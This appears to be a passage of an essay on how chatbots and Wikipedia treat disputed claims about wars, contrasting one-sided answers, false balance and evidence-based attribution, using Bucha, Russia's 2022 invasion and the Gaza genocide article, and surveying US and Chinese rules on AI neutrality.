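This matters more in a war, where one side may publish such pages deliberately. Suppose a search returns eight reports that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha and two Russian state media pages claiming that Ukraine staged the killings. The plain statement that Russian troops killed civilians has a count score of 1, the worst possible. "Accounts differ over who was responsible" would probably score 0, because every page supports part of it. A developer who trained a model to lower its score could inadvertently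 teach it false balance.

### One question, three answers

The question "Why did Russia invade Ukraine in 2022?" mixes an event, its causes and the justification for it. Here are three ways to answer it:

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| One side's account as fact | Russia began a special military operation to protect the people of Donbas from genocide and to remove a Nazi government in Kyiv. |
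| False balance | It depends on one's perspective. Russia says it was protecting people in Donbas and its own security. Ukraine and its allies call the invasion unprovoked aggression. Both sides have legitimate concerns. |
| Settled facts, attributed justifications and remaining disputes | Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and international investigations have documented its role as the aggressor. President Vladimir Putin said the aim was to protect people in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, from genocide and to "denazify" the country. No credible investigation has found such a genocide, and Ukraine had an elected government. Scholars still disagree about Putin's reasons, including how much NATO's expansion mattered compared with Putin's view that Ukraine is not a separate nation. |

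The one-sided answer presents the Russian government's justification as an explanation. An answer could make a similar mistake in the other direction. "Putin invaded to rebuild the Soviet Union" describes a real invasion but treats one interpretation of Putin's motives as settled.

The falsely balanced answer is harder to fault sentence by sentence, because it reports both governments' positions more or less correctly. Its opening phrase comes from a real chatbot answer to a similar question, which Samokhodskyi quotes. The answer does not mention that investigators have tested the claim of genocide, or that whether the invasion happened is a separate question from why it happened.

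The last answer describes only the motives as disputed, because the evidence about them leaves room for disagreement. It doesn't describe the invasion itself that way, even though the Russian government rejects the word. It is also the longest answer, so if a user wants a shorter one, the model should cut both the justification and the evidence against it. Keeping only the justification would repeat the problem with the falsely balanced version.

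### When a flag makes a fact look doubtful

Samokhodskyi objects to false balance mainly because it creates doubt where the evidence is clear, which is often the aim of propaganda. A government doesn't need to persuade readers that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre if chatbot answers present the question as a difference of opinion. Flagging every disputed claim would help such denials create doubt, and a network of websites could make them look widespread.

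The best reply is that labels should depend on the evidence, not on whether someone disputes the claim. Samokhodskyi accepts neutrality on political questions such as taxes and immigration, and objects only to extending it to documented facts. On this view, a chatbot can mention that Russia denies responsibility for Bucha, but it should present the denial as Russia's position and not as a reason to doubt what happened.

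This rule is hard to apply. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi also criticises a chatbot for answering that a full understanding of the conflict requires acknowledging concerns about NATO's expansion. Citing those concerns to justify the invasion would be false balance, but including them in an account of its causes would not.

Evidence can also change after an event is labelled "disputed". That label may be accurate on the first day of an attack, when outsiders may not know who fired, but an investigation may have settled the matter a month later. A model with web search can use the new finding in its answers the same day, while training labels can't be updated that quickly. This is a practical reason to put judgements about evidence in answers and limit training labels to facts that don't change, such as who published a document and when.

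### Due weight and its critics

Wikipedia has applied a similar rule for years. Its editors are supposed to describe disputes without taking part in them, and to give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable published sources, a principle called due weight. An article on the shape of the Earth doesn't have to treat the flat-Earth theory as an equal alternative, even if many people post about it.

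Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticizes it, rejects this approach. In one of the *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*, Sanger argues that invoking "false balance" means picking winners regardless of how common each view is among the public, which is the opposite of neutrality. Sanger is right that due weight requires someone to judge which sources are reliable, but weighting views by their popularity also requires someone to decide which public to count.

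A dispute over Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" shows that the rule can leave room for serious disagreement. The article stated Israel's destruction of the Palestinian people as fact, without attribution. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, objected that the claim of genocide was "highly contested". The Jewish Chronicle reported that Wales proposed opening instead with the statement that various governments, organisations and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

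Wales's wording attributes the claim and marks it as disputed, but gives no evidence. A reader wouldn't learn which bodies took which position, or what they had found about intent. Supporters of the existing wording could argue that the article's many sources justified it, and supporters of Wales's version could answer that a legal judgement needs more than a count of sources. An opening that set out the main findings and who had reached them would tell readers more than either version.

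Semafor notes that chatbots get much of their information from Wikipedia, so whether its editors attribute a disputed claim or state it without attribution, a chatbot may repeat it in the same form.

### Who decides

Wikipedia at least settles these questions in public. Administrators had locked the Gaza article over disputes about its neutrality before Wales commented, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*. Anyone can read the arguments on the article's discussion page. A chatbot's developer makes the same kind of decision when it writes instructions for the people or models that grade answers, but users usually see only the result. Developers could publish their criteria for calling a claim settled, along with examples from several wars, so people on each side could check whether their government's denials got the same treatment as the enemy's.

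Governments have also begun to set rules. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

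The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Models must put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Because the information must be reliable, a baseless denial wouldn't be enough to make a fact uncertain, but the memo doesn't specify who decides what is reliable. Developers also must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

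Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff that agencies must enforce both principles. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It doesn't apply to national security systems or stop companies from selling other models to the public, though a company may prefer to build one model for all its customers.

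China's interim measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, are much broader. They cover services offered to the public in China and require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the country's image. Unlike the American principles as written, these rules can prohibit an accurate answer. Both governments still reserve the right to judge whether a model complies, and both have a stake in how models describe their countries' wars.

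Under the American memo, agencies may also ask a seller to disclose any changes made to a model to comply with another government's rules. If developers published this information, including changes made for the US government, users could see which flags were based on evidence and which were added to satisfy a regulator.
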